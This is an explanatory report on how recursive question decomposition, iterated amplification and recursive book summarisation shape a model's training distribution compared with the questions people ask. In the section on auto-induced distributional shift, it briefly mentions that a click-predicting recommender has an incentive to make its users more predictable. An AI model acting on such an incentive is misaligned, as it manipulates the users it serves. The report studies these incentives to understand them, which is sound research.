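# Training on Sub-Questions: How Recursive Decomposition Shapes What a Model Learns and How That Differs from the Questions People Ask

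## Root questions, sub-questions and the training distribution that links them

Question decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the answers. Researchers also use it to train language models. They have a model answer a hard question this way, then train it on the results. The model is therefore trained on many questions that nobody would ask for their own sake, and it may be trained on few of the questions that people do ask.

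A *root question* is one that somebody asks because they want the answer. A *sub-question* is one that comes up only because its answer helps with another question. Sub-questions can have their own sub-questions, so the questions form a tree with the root question at the top. The questions at the bottom, which the model answers without splitting them further, are the *leaves*. A question's *depth* is its distance from the root, and its *height* is its distance from the farthest leaf below it.

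In *supervised learning*, a trainer supplies questions with target answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) to make those answers more likely. "Question" has a wide sense here. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, count image recognition as question answering, with the picture as the question and its label as the answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a person or a program scores the model's own answers instead of supplying targets, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

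*Distillation* means training a model to do in one step what a slower process does in many. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses multiplication as an example. A model that can add numbers and multiply single digits can work out 8 × 17 by answering 8 × 10 and 8 × 7 in separate calls and adding the results. Using several calls to achieve what one call could not is called *amplification*. Distillation then trains the model to write 136 directly. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, alternates the two on harder and harder questions. A *curriculum* is a rule for which questions a model is trained on, and when. Christiano and colleagues began with problems of size 8 and raised the size each time the model reached 85%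 accuracy.

### One question, split twice

*Researchy Questions* (Rosset, Chung and colleagues, 2024) collected about 96,000 questions that people typed into a commercial search engine, keeping only those that seemed to need a long answer drawing on several points of view. One was about the economics of public transport. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to break it into sub-questions without looking anything up. The first split gave four questions: what public transport is, what its direct economic benefits are, what its indirect benefits are, and how the benefits compare with the costs. The second split gave eleven more, including two under indirect benefits about how public transport reduces congestion and how it improves access to jobs and schools. The full tree, including the root, has 16 questions.

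Sub-questions are narrower than the root questions they come from. Rosset and colleagues took care to filter out root questions with short factual answers, yet the first sub-question in GPT-4's plan could be answered with a dictionary. Over the full collection, GPT-4 produced an average of 14.3 sub-questions per root question, plus 12.6 queries for a search engine. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions whose answers combine a few facts from different documents, it averaged 3.8 sub-questions.

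Wording also changes when one machine writes the questions and another reads them. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the models' web queries had fewer than 10 to 15. When a model searched, it typically issued two to four queries, depending on the platform, and it added dates, places and names in later rounds. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, compared human queries with the queries that search agents derived from them. The agents' queries used question words such as "why" and "how" 25–50% less often, and about 5% of them had spelling errors, compared with 16% of the human queries.

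Whether machine-written questions are shorter than human ones depends on which human questions they are compared with. The two studies seem to disagree about length, but they used different kinds of human questions. Pezzuti and colleagues found little difference on their two sets of search-engine queries, while the people in the other study were chatting. The agents that Pezzuti and colleagues ran were also small (3 and 7 billion parameters), so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

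The last difference is easy to overlook in GPT-4's plan, because each of its questions mentions public transport again and makes sense alone. Many sub-questions don't make sense alone. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One branch covers the likely construction costs and has two steps. The first is to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost, and the second is to work out how this project differs from them. Anyone who received only the second step would need *context* from higher up the tree to know which project it meant, and the *earlier answer* from the first step to know which projects to compare it with.

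### The induced distribution

Comparing a model's training questions with the questions people ask requires a way to count both. The *root distribution*, D0, gives the probability of each root question, which is how often people ask it relative to everything else they ask. The *induced distribution* gives the probability of drawing each question at random from a pool of training questions. This pool is built by decomposing a large number of root questions drawn from D0 and collecting every question from every tree, including the roots.

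There is a formula for it. Let K(q′ given q) be the expected number of times that answering question q leads the model to ask q′ directly. Treat D0 as a row of numbers with one entry per question, and K as a table with one row per asking question and one column per question asked. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of times each question turns up at depth 1:

(D0K)(q′) = Σ D0(q) · K(q′ given q), summed over all q.

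Multiplying by K again gives the expected counts at depth 2, and so on down. The expected number of visits to each question, anywhere in a tree, is therefore

V = D0 + D0K + D0K² + D0K³ + …

The sum is finite as long as the splitting stops at some fixed depth. The entries of V add up to N, the average number of questions in a tree. Dividing V by N turns the counts into a probability distribution, D1.

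If each question splits into three sub-questions and the splitting goes three levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions.

| Depth | Height | Questions | Share of the induced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the root) | 3 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 22.5% |
| 3 (the leaves) | 0 | 27 | 67.5% |

Three sub-questions per question is a modest choice. In the data behind *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024), most problems had two to six sub-questions, with a mean of 4.0, and easier problems tended to have fewer. With four sub-questions per question, the same three levels make a tree of 85 questions, of which the root makes up 1.2% and the leaves 75%.

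Because sub-questions are drawn from one common pile, root questions with larger trees contribute more to it. Suppose half of the root questions resembled HotpotQA, with 3.8 sub-questions each, and half resembled the search-engine questions of Rosset and colleagues, with 14.3 each. About 79% of the sub-questions would then come from the second half. Similarly, if many different roots lead to the same leaf, V adds up all those visits, so a question that no one person cares much about can become one of the most common in the pile.

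The *training distribution* is the mix of questions on which the model is trained. The designer chooses it, and it need not be D1. Christiano and colleagues say it must be broad enough to cover both the questions of interest and the sub-questions, and must be chosen carefully because it determines how the model divides its limited capacity. In their experiments they could specify a suitable distribution directly, but they say that in a realistic setting the designer would start from D0 and have to construct the rest. Evans and colleagues listed the choice of distribution over sub-problems as an open research question and asked whether there are principles for making it. A *mismatch* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution on which people later use or judge the model.

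### What a low average error guarantees

Suppose a designer trains a model on the induced distribution, and the model answers a fraction e of questions from that distribution incorrectly. How high can its error rate be on root questions?

A tree of N questions then contains N × e wrong answers on average. The root is one of the questions in the tree, so the probability that it is wrong can't be larger than that. In symbols, V(q) is at least D0(q) for every question, because the sum for V begins with D0. It follows that D0(q) ≤ N · D1(q). Write err(q) for the probability that the model answers q wrongly. Then

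root error = Σ D0(q) · err(q) ≤ N · Σ D1(q) · err(q) = N · e.

For the tree of 40, the root error can be as high as 40% when the average error is 1%. A thousand such trees contain 40,000 questions, so a 1% error rate means 400 mistakes, and all 400 could be on the thousand root questions. At an average error of 2.5%, the model could get every root question wrong. A single training curve that flattens out at 97% accuracy is therefore compatible with complete failure on the root questions, which are the only ones people care about.

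A designer can recover a good part of the guarantee by drawing half of the training questions from D0 and half from D1. An error of e on this mix means an error of at most 2e on each half, so a 1% error on the mix means at most 2% on the roots and at most 2% on the induced distribution. However, this raises the share of root questions in the training mix from 2.5% to just over 51%, and if they are the hardest questions in the tree, a 1% error will be much harder to reach.

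Training on root questions alone has the opposite problem, and it is worse. If D0 gives a sub-question probability zero, a model can have a root error of zero and still get that sub-question wrong every time. No factor like N bounds the error on sub-questions. These errors matter even when the root answers are right, because amplification uses the answers to sub-questions in the training targets for the questions above them, so the errors spread upwards.

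Showing the sub-questions in training examples doesn't necessarily help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in two ways on nested arithmetic. In one version, the network read the entire written-out working as a single text. In the other, it read only the current sub-problem and passed the answer back up. Both versions were nearly perfect on new problems of the same kind. The researchers then prove a result about the first version. Suppose some rule about the entire text fits the training data and is simpler than any rule that relies on the sub-problem alone. A network that learns this simpler rule will get at least one step right within the full working but wrong when the same sub-problem appears by itself.

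They also built training sets that contained such a shortcut. In one, a number from deep in the working always equalled the final answer. When they broke that link at test time, the accuracy of the network that read everything fell from 100% to 7%, and in 93% of cases it copied the number. The network that saw only sub-problems still got 87%. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these results show that the failure can happen and can be nearly total, but they are little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

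The N × e bound has its own large omission, which is generalisation: the effect that learning one question has on the answers to others. The derivation uses nothing about how questions relate, so it has to allow for a model that masters 39 questions in the tree and learns nothing from them about the fortieth. Real networks are seldom like that. Practice on 8 × 7 plausibly helps with 8 × 17, in which case the root error would be far below the bound. Interference is possible as well, with practice on leaves crowding out what the roots need. Arithmetic on distributions can't decide between these, and experiments have to. The bound also measures error against correct answers, whereas in distillation the trainer usually only knows how well the model matches the amplified answers, which may themselves be wrong. (Sequential decisions, as in games, have mismatch bounds of their own.)

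### Four kinds of mismatch

Sub-questions tend to be easier than their root questions, and shorter and more plainly worded. Pezzuti and colleagues warn that software trained to classify human queries may therefore do worse on machine-written ones, although they measured only how the queries differ and did not test whether performance drops. A model trained on short, specific sub-questions may likewise do worse on a rambling human question. Some sub-questions are harder than their roots. For example, a network might learn to predict a property of a molecule from measured examples, but never learn the quantum-mechanical calculation that a physicist would use as a step in solving the same problem.

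Even if every root question appears in training, it may appear too rarely for the model to learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that what a model learns from one kind of data can jump abruptly as that data's share of the mix grows, rather than rising in proportion. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained with biographies at 20%, still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one around 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a model of limited size does best, on average, by using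 its capacity where it reduces overall error most, and below a certain share, that means learning the web text instead of the biographies.

A root share of 2.5% looks alarming against those thresholds, but they apply only loosely to root questions. Invented biographies have nothing in common with web text or with one another, so the model has to store each fact separately, whereas a root question usually draws on the same skills as its parts. The threshold also falls as models grow. Still, Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jump when the rare material was a calculation (the slope of a line through two points), so the effect isn't confined to memorised facts.

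The same question may appear with different surrounding text in training and in use. The example program in *Recursive amplification*, a tutorial from the research organisation Ought, sends the model each sub-question without the question it is meant to help answer. It also sends all the sub-questions at once, so no answer can inform the next question. The tutorial leaves changing both as an exercise for the reader. Deployed systems rely heavily on context. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in a model's first round of search queries to the conversation history, and only 30% to the latest prompt. Reweighting the training mix can correct a mismatch in how often questions appear, but it can't correct a mismatch in context, because the texts themselves differ.

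Showing the model only the sub-problem partly solves this. Yang and colleagues prove that a model that sees a sub-problem in isolation, and answered it correctly in training, will answer it correctly inside any larger problem that contains it. The proof covers only sub-problems the model has already seen, and it requires each one to include everything needed to answer it. The question about how "this project" differs does not meet that requirement.

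Some of what a model reads in a decomposition is its own earlier output, so these inputs change as training changes the model, even if the root questions stay the same. This is called *auto-induced distributional shift*. Christiano and colleagues encountered it when they trained a second network to imitate the person who splits the questions and combines the answers. The main model produced the answers to be combined, and because that model kept improving, they had to retrain the second network throughout.

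The shift affects which questions come up as well as what they contain. If the next sub-question depends on the last answer, K changes with the model, even though it looks like a fixed table in the formula, and the induced distribution changes too. Pezzuti and colleagues recorded one run in which an agent went through 186 rounds for a single root question. In the common pile, that run counts for as much as 186 runs of one round each, so a designer who didn't inspect the pile would train the model heavily on examples of being stuck. Repeated training on a model's own output can also move it steadily away from the data it started with. According to *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), the size and direction of that drift depend on the original data, so the same procedure can amplify a bias with one dataset and reduce it with another.

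## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks so large that no person can do them or judge the results, such as managing the security of a big computer network. With no correct answers to learn from, the model has to learn from answers it helped produce. The choice of training questions determines what the model practises, as in any training, but it also affects how good the training targets are, because each target is built from the model's own answers to sub-questions.

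### How a training target comes about

Call the model in training X. H is the person who splits questions and combines the answers, and H′ is the network that learns to imitate H, so that H doesn't have to take part in every example. All the training questions come from one distribution, D. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Draw a question from D. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, H asks the next, and after a fixed number of these H gives a final answer. Store the whole exchange.
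2. Train H′ to predict every sub-question and final answer that H produced.
3. Draw another question from D and answer it in the same way, with H′ in place of H. Store only the question and the final answer.
4. Train X to give that final answer directly.

X answers each sub-question in a single call without splitting it further, so each target rests on one step of decomposition. For a question of height 5, X's answers to questions of height 4 replace any further decomposition. The sub-questions that come up in process 3 don't enter X's training data, so X gets better at a sub-question only if D also produces it as a question in its own right.

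At first, X answers at random and is no help to H. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. X therefore learns easier questions first, even though D mixes easy and hard questions from the start. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the same work, describes a more staged process, in which the researchers sample small subtasks first and move on to larger ones once the system can do them. The paper does not schedule questions by height in this way. In a fully staged version, X would only need to stay good at the level directly below the current one, since the new targets would depend only on that level. Because training includes all heights at once, X has to be good at every level except the top for the targets to be right.

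The training targets change as X improves. To stabilize them, Christiano and colleagues answered sub-questions using a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 training batches, rather than the latest X. In early experiments, this seemed to make training more stable without slowing it much.

### The tasks and the result

In the experiments, H was a short program instead of a person. Each question came with a *context*, such as a graph or a table of values, which H never saw in full. H could look up small facts in the context by asking *primitive questions*, whose correct answers came directly from the data instead of from X.

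| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of definitions? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
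| Union find | What label does this point's connected group carry? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It took about twice as much computation per question, because producing a target means calling both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not beating it.

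Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 queries in the table. An expert therefore had to supply less, but X did not learn from fewer questions. A run of 100,000 batches, with 50 contexts per batch and 64 questions per context, goes through about 32 million different question-answer pairs if each pair appears ten times, though the true number is somewhat lower because the contexts start small. H′ generated these pairs. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries to H, since imitating a person who splits up messy problems might require a good language model. They also say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

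"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" reports accuracy on permutation powering separately for each "recursion depth", which this report calls height. X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system, as expected, since it learns by imitating that system. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each height than X was one level down, because it needs several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

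### What D has to cover

The *coverage condition* requires that if D can produce a question q, and answering q leads H to ask q′, then D can also produce q′. Applied repeatedly, the condition covers the whole tree of sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues chose D by hand so that every sub-question had "reasonable probability" under it, which is more than the condition requires.

Suppose D for the shuffling task contained only the hardest questions, with 32 to 63 rounds. H would split each into two questions with 16 to 31 rounds, on which X never trains. X's answers to those would begin as noise, so the targets for the hardest questions would also be noise, and nothing in the process would correct them. This is worse than training on root questions alone in ordinary supervised learning, where the roots at least come with correct answers. Here X would fail on the roots as well as the sub-questions,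 and generalisation couldn't help because X would have seen no correct answers to generalise from.

Meeting the condition still leaves the proportions open.

### Powers of a permutation

A *permutation* σ is a fixed shuffle of a set of items, here up to 64 of them. Write σ(x) for the place where item x lands after one round, and σᵏ(x) for where it lands after k rounds. The questions ask for σᵏ(x), with k from 2 to 63. H halves k using two rules:

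σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ⁴⁵(x), H asks X for σ²²(x) and gets y. It then asks for σ²²(y) and gets z. Finally, it looks up σ(z), a primitive question, and returns the result. To find σᵏ(x) when k is 2 or 3, H needs only look-ups and doesn't call X.

This task avoids the context mismatch found in everyday decompositions, because the sub-question comes with the same shuffle as its parent and includes the earlier answer, y. If x is a random item, then so is y, because a shuffle sends different items to different places, so only k changes further down the tree.

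Each halving removes one binary digit from k, so the exponents fall into five bands. A full recursion starting from k = 45 would make one call with k = 45, two with 22, four with 11, eight with 5 and sixteen with 2, for a total of 31 calls. The table compares three ways to set the mix of exponents.

| k | Different exponents | Every k equally likely | Every call in a full recursion from the hardest band | Rule used by Christiano and colleagues |
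|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | 32 | 51.6% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 16–31 | 16 | 25.8% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 8–15 | 8 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 4–7 | 4 | 6.5% | 25.8% | 20% |
| 2–3 | 2 | 3.2% | 51.6% | 20% |

The first two mixes give the bands the same shares in reverse order, because each band has twice as many different exponents as the band below it but gets half as many calls. Christiano and colleagues picked the position of k's leading binary digit at random from the five possibilities and then filled in the lower digits at random, which gives each band a fifth of the training.

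A designer could defend any of the three. The case for making every k equally likely is that X has the most to learn in the hardest band, which contains over half of the exponents and requires X to get through the most rounds in a single call.

The case for the full-recursion mix rests on how errors accumulate. Training never runs the full recursion, but the recursion's errors still appear because each target inherits the mistakes in the answers used to produce it. Suppose that in every band X fails to match its target 1% of the time, independently, and that one wrong answer spoils the result. The error rate is then 1% for k = 2 or 3. In the next band it is about 3%, because H needs two right answers from X, and X then has to copy the result correctly. The rates after that are 7%, 14% and 27%, the last being the chance that at least one of 31 calls goes wrong. Failures in the lowest band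 therefore contribute about sixteen times as much to the error rate on the hardest questions as failures in the highest band, and the full-recursion mix divides practice among the bands in the same proportions.

The mixes also differ in how often the targets rely on a band for each time X practises it. For every training question in a band below the top, H calls X on that band four times when every k is equally likely, twice under the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, and once under the full-recursion mix. The equal shares under Christiano and colleagues' rule are a reasonable compromise between the two extremes. But the paper reports only one D for each task, so the result shows that equal shares were good enough for X to learn the task, not how much worse another mix would have been.

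Drawing questions uniformly can favor hard questions in one task and easy ones in another. In permutation powering, it put more than half of the weight on the hardest band. In wildcard search, only one of the 665 six-digit patterns with at least one gap consists entirely of gaps. That pattern is the hardest, because its answer is the sum of all 64 values, but it would make up only 0.15% of training if every pattern were equally likely. Christiano and colleagues again balanced the difficulty levels, by first drawing the number of gaps from 1 to 6 and then a pattern with that many. For the other three tasks they drew questions at random, which works because a sub-question there is often just another question about the same context, such as the value of another variable in the same list.

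In the shortest path task, H looks for the first step from x to y by asking X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, H asks X for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. The answer improves through comparison instead of being assembled from parts. Expert iteration, the method behind several game-playing programs, works in a similar way. A full recursion would never end, so the expected number of visits to each question is infinite, and the formula gives no induced distribution to train on unless the designer cuts the recursion off at some depth. Training on one step at a time avoids this problem.

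### A separate schedule for size

Christiano and colleagues used the curriculum, with its 85% threshold, to control the size of the context (the number of items in the shuffle or points in the graph), not k. The largest size was 64. At any moment, half of the training questions had the current maximum size, and the rest were spread over smaller sizes. The need for a curriculum isn't specific to amplification, since supervised learning needed one too.

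The two choices still interact. The 85% is an average over the questions in D, so the same threshold can be a much stricter test under one distribution than under another. Ignoring the mix of sizes, if each band held a fifth of the questions, X could pass with only 25% of the hardest band right, provided it was perfect on the other four. If every k were equally likely, it would need at least 71% on the hardest band.

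The test set used another mix of sizes, with a third of the examples at size 64, a third at size 8 and the rest in between. Christiano and colleagues chose this mix so that the curves would show progress clearly. They report that the curves look essentially the same when they test only on the hardest sizes reached so far.

### Many kinds of question in one model

Christiano and colleagues trained a fresh model for each task, and most sub-questions were smaller versions of the question above them. Evans and colleagues wanted a single model to handle many kinds of decomposition, starting with school mathematics. One of their examples defines g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ and asks for the derivative of f at x = 1. A model could first write f as the polynomial 3x³ + x² − 2x, then differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and finally substitute x = 1 to get 9.

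Expanding, differentiating and substituting are three different skills, so D now has to determine how much the model practises each one, as well as how hard each exercise is. No trick with binary digits will do that. Evans and colleagues were discussing this setting when they raised their open question about the distribution over sub-problems.

Evans and colleagues could draw root questions from a program by Saxton and colleagues that generates unlimited school mathematics problems. The best supervised model at the time got 76% of these problems right, or 50% when the quantities went beyond the range seen in training. Since the program builds its problems by combining simpler ones, running it backwards would produce decompositions. Evans and colleagues doubted that these would be the best ones for training, because useful steps might be finer or coarser than the program's.

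They also sketched a way to adjust the mix of questions automatically. If X already answers some class of questions perfectly, the trainer can save computation by skipping the slow amplified process on that class and picking the questions from which X has most to learn. In permutation powering, however, this could backfire. If the trainer dropped k = 2 and 3 once X had mastered them, X might slowly forget them, which would corrupt the targets for k = 4 to 7. X may therefore still need some practice on mastered sub-questions for as long as other targets depend on them.

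Evans and colleagues suggested training X to predict when it is likely to be wrong, so that in deployment it could answer familiar questions in one call and split the rest into sub-questions.

### Questions that nobody can sample yet

In all of these cases the designer can write down the questions in advance. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. One commenter argued that the range of relevant questions widens with every round, because a more capable system takes on harder problems. Each version of the model would have to recognise questions outside what it was trained on. To train that ability properly, a designer would need samples of the questions that will come up many rounds later, which nobody has. Small failure rates also add up, so if each of ten versions has a 1% chance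 of missing such a question, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

Christiano corrected part of this account, pointing out that the system splits a hard question rather than passing it back to an earlier, weaker version of itself. After enough splits, an unfamiliar question should turn into familiar ones. In permutation powering, for example, a question with k = 100 lies outside D, but H splits it into two questions with k = 50, which D covers. This task is an unusually favorable case, though, because its sub-questions always keep the same form.

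He agreed on the main point, writing that the distribution shifts and that one needs "a guarantee on a distribution that you can't sample from". He called this clearly hard, but significantly easier than the full problem.

In several forum discussions, he proposed remedies that depend on how bad a mistake would be. For ordinary mistakes, he suggested collecting the questions the system receives and training on those. Earlier versions of the model would train on the sub-questions that arise in answering them, which are more or less the induced distribution, kept up to date. The model may do badly just after the distribution shifts, but the total loss over time stays limited as long as training continues.

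Retraining comes too late if a single mistake can do irreversible harm. For these cases Christiano hoped for a model that may be wrong about what people want but treats its guess as provisional and avoids any step that can't be undone. He suggested searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them, proving mathematically that no such inputs exist, and inspecting the inside of the network. He imagined that about half of the top-level training questions would be about whether the current model is safe. Hardly any user would ask that, so the training questions would deliberately differ a great deal from the questions people ask. He described avoiding catastrophic mistakes as possibly the diciest part of the scheme, and that seems right, because it relies on techniques that were immature when he wrote, while the plan for ordinary mistakes relies on familiar ones.

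Another participant in the prize thread argued that keeping sub-questions small, and limiting what each copy of the model reads, keeps training similar to use. The people who demonstrate how to split questions process only a modest amount of fairly normal information. If later models could read everything that earlier ones produced, their inputs would be much larger and come from stranger circumstances. But these limits also make the model less capable. A human translator, for example, relies on a feel for the language that nobody knows how to break into small steps. One critic concluded that on such tasks the method could be either safe or competitive, but not both.

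In another example from the thread, X has been trained on the right kind of problem and still gets no benefit. Suppose X has learned to find short binary strings that pass some test, and does so quickly because it has learned which first digit usually works. To find a string one digit longer, H asks X for a solution starting with 0 and another starting with 1. Both sub-questions fix the first digit, so X's shortcut is useless. A reply proposed also training X to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. H could ask for that estimate and search the more promising half first, which saves time on average but not in the worst case. The critic answered that this only helps with shortcuts H already knows how to ask about. If the reply is on the right track, D needs some questions that aren't parts of any solution and only steer the search.

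### Why decompose at all?

Stuhlmüller's *Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk about Ought's research on solving problems through many small, separate tasks, drew a more basic objection. If the next model trains only on root questions and their answers, it makes no difference whether those answers came from a huge tree of tiny steps or from a few experts thinking normally. The experts would be far more efficient, which leaves no clear reason to write out all the small steps and then discard them.

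The objector saw part of the answer, which is that decomposition is worthwhile when the root question is too hard for any expert, since there is then no other source of good answers. A reply pointed to Christiano's later account of Ought's experiments, which used decomposition to judge answers. In one set-up, the judge chose between two answers about a long article while reading only a few hundred characters of it. The judge asked sub-questions of experts, some of whom were trying to mislead, and checked disputed sub-answers in the same way. The small steps were meant to let someone with little time or knowledge tell good work from bad.

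The objection also doesn't match the training Christiano and colleagues used, in which X learned from questions at every level. If D had contained only the hardest shuffling questions, producing a correct target would have required the full recursion, with 30 calls below the root. Because D also contained the easier bands, two calls to X were enough. Each additional band roughly doubles the number of calls in the full recursion, but a target still takes only two.

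Training a model on small, readable steps does not ensure that it will reason in small, readable steps. Christiano and colleagues say that the finished model will generally not follow the decomposition it learned from, and may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient.

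## Summarising books from summaries of their parts

In the 2018 experiments, every question had one correct answer that a program could check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to summarising whole novels, a task where only people can judge whether an answer is good. The team used GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models that could read only 2,048 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. The team, which included Christiano, described the method as iterated amplification with two changes: a fixed program does all the splitting, and training starts from the leaves instead of covering every height at once.

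They split the task mainly to save human time. A person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single sub-task took. The people who produced their roughly 100,000 labels could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the same time.

The program cuts a book into passages, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it can, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries in order, has the model summarise the result, and repeats this until one summary remains. A task whose input consists of summaries is a *composition task*. The model also gets as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit, to provide context from earlier in the story.

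| Height | Input | Longest summary allowed | Tasks per book | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 600 tokens of book text | 128 tokens | About 200 | 89% |
| 1 | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 | 9% |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 | 1% |
| 3 (the root) | The summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 | Under 0.5% |

The counts for the two lowest levels are averages from Wu and colleagues, and the 3 is the number of groups needed for 20 summaries with at most 8 per group. The root is an even smaller share of this tree than of the tree of 40 questions.

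### Labels at single nodes

To collect a label, the researchers picked one node and ran their best model on everything below it. A person then either wrote a summary of that node's input (a *demonstration*) or chose the better of two model summaries (a *comparison*). The summariser first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from the comparisons to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model rated highly. Each node was a separate episode, and no reward passed between nodes. If a leaf summary left out the murderer's name, training did not penalise the model for the confusion this caused two levels up.

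Wu and colleagues started with separate models for heights 0 and 1, then used a single model for all heights, which worked better. A Bengali summariser in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses a separate merging model, but that model starts from what the passage model has learned.

The tasks in the tree share a format, and Wu and colleagues call them extremely similar, but their input texts differ. A leaf task contains a novelist's prose, with dialogue and scenery, whereas a composition task contains condensed prose written by a model, including its mistakes. The labellers' instructions differed too. For tasks higher in the tree, labellers were also meant to reward summaries that described larger arcs and themes instead of listing events.

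Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, even if that text was wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who sees only the passage may well accept this. At the next level, the proposal is part of the input, so a summary that repeats it counts as accurate. The summary of the book can therefore be false even if labellers give every summary full marks.

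### Inputs that change when the model is retrained

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift*, using the example of a content recommender that affects who uses it. They were mainly concerned with incentives, such as the incentive for a recommender scored on predicting clicks to make its users more predictable. The book summariser has no such incentive at the leaves, because no reward is passed down from higher levels, but its inputs still shift.

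Suppose labellers have compared many height-1 summaries, all built on the output of one leaf model, and the researchers then train that model further on leaves, which changes its style. Something like this happened during the project, when reinforcement learning left the model with a strong tendency to open its summaries with "[X] reflects". The height-1 task then receives a dozen short paragraphs, many with the same opening, that are unlike anything in its training data. Its own summaries change as a result, so both changes affect the inputs to height 2. The shift also builds up through the book, because later passages come with summaries of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues considered it worst late in the book and high in the tree.

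They did not measure the shift systematically, but they report that more training on leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. Something therefore outweighed any harm from the unfamiliar inputs, and there are at least two possible explanations. Clearer leaf summaries are easier to summarise, and because one model does both jobs, practice on leaves may have made it a better summariser in general. Giving old and new leaf summaries to one unchanged model would separate the two effects.

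### From the first leaves to the full tree

The researchers saw little point in paying people to label composition tasks while the leaf summaries were still poor, so they trained in three phases. The first used only the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, the *first leaves*. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the one height-1 task that combines them, which completes the *first subtree*. They then trained on the full tree. They describe the timing of the phase changes as ad hoc.

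For the full tree, the researchers chose a depth at random and then a random task at that depth. In a tree with four levels, each level therefore gets a quarter of the new labels, although the root is under 0.5% of the tasks and the leaves are 89%. The shift in the training data was smaller because the researchers kept all the labels from earlier phases. Similarly, for reinforcement learning they picked a random depth, trained on a run of tasks one level below it, and then trained on the task that combines their outputs. About a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves.

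Training on the first subtree keeps the proportions of tasks roughly right, which full-tree training does not, but it lacks full-tree training's complete coverage. If each round of reinforcement learning goes through 10 to 13 leaves and one composition task, leaves make up 91–93% of the training tasks, close to their 89% share in a whole book. But the model never trains on anything above height 1, or on anything beyond about the first 5% of the book.

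### How the two compared

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model could have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on over 15%. On average, its summaries scored far below the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Training on the first subtree did about as well as training on the full tree.

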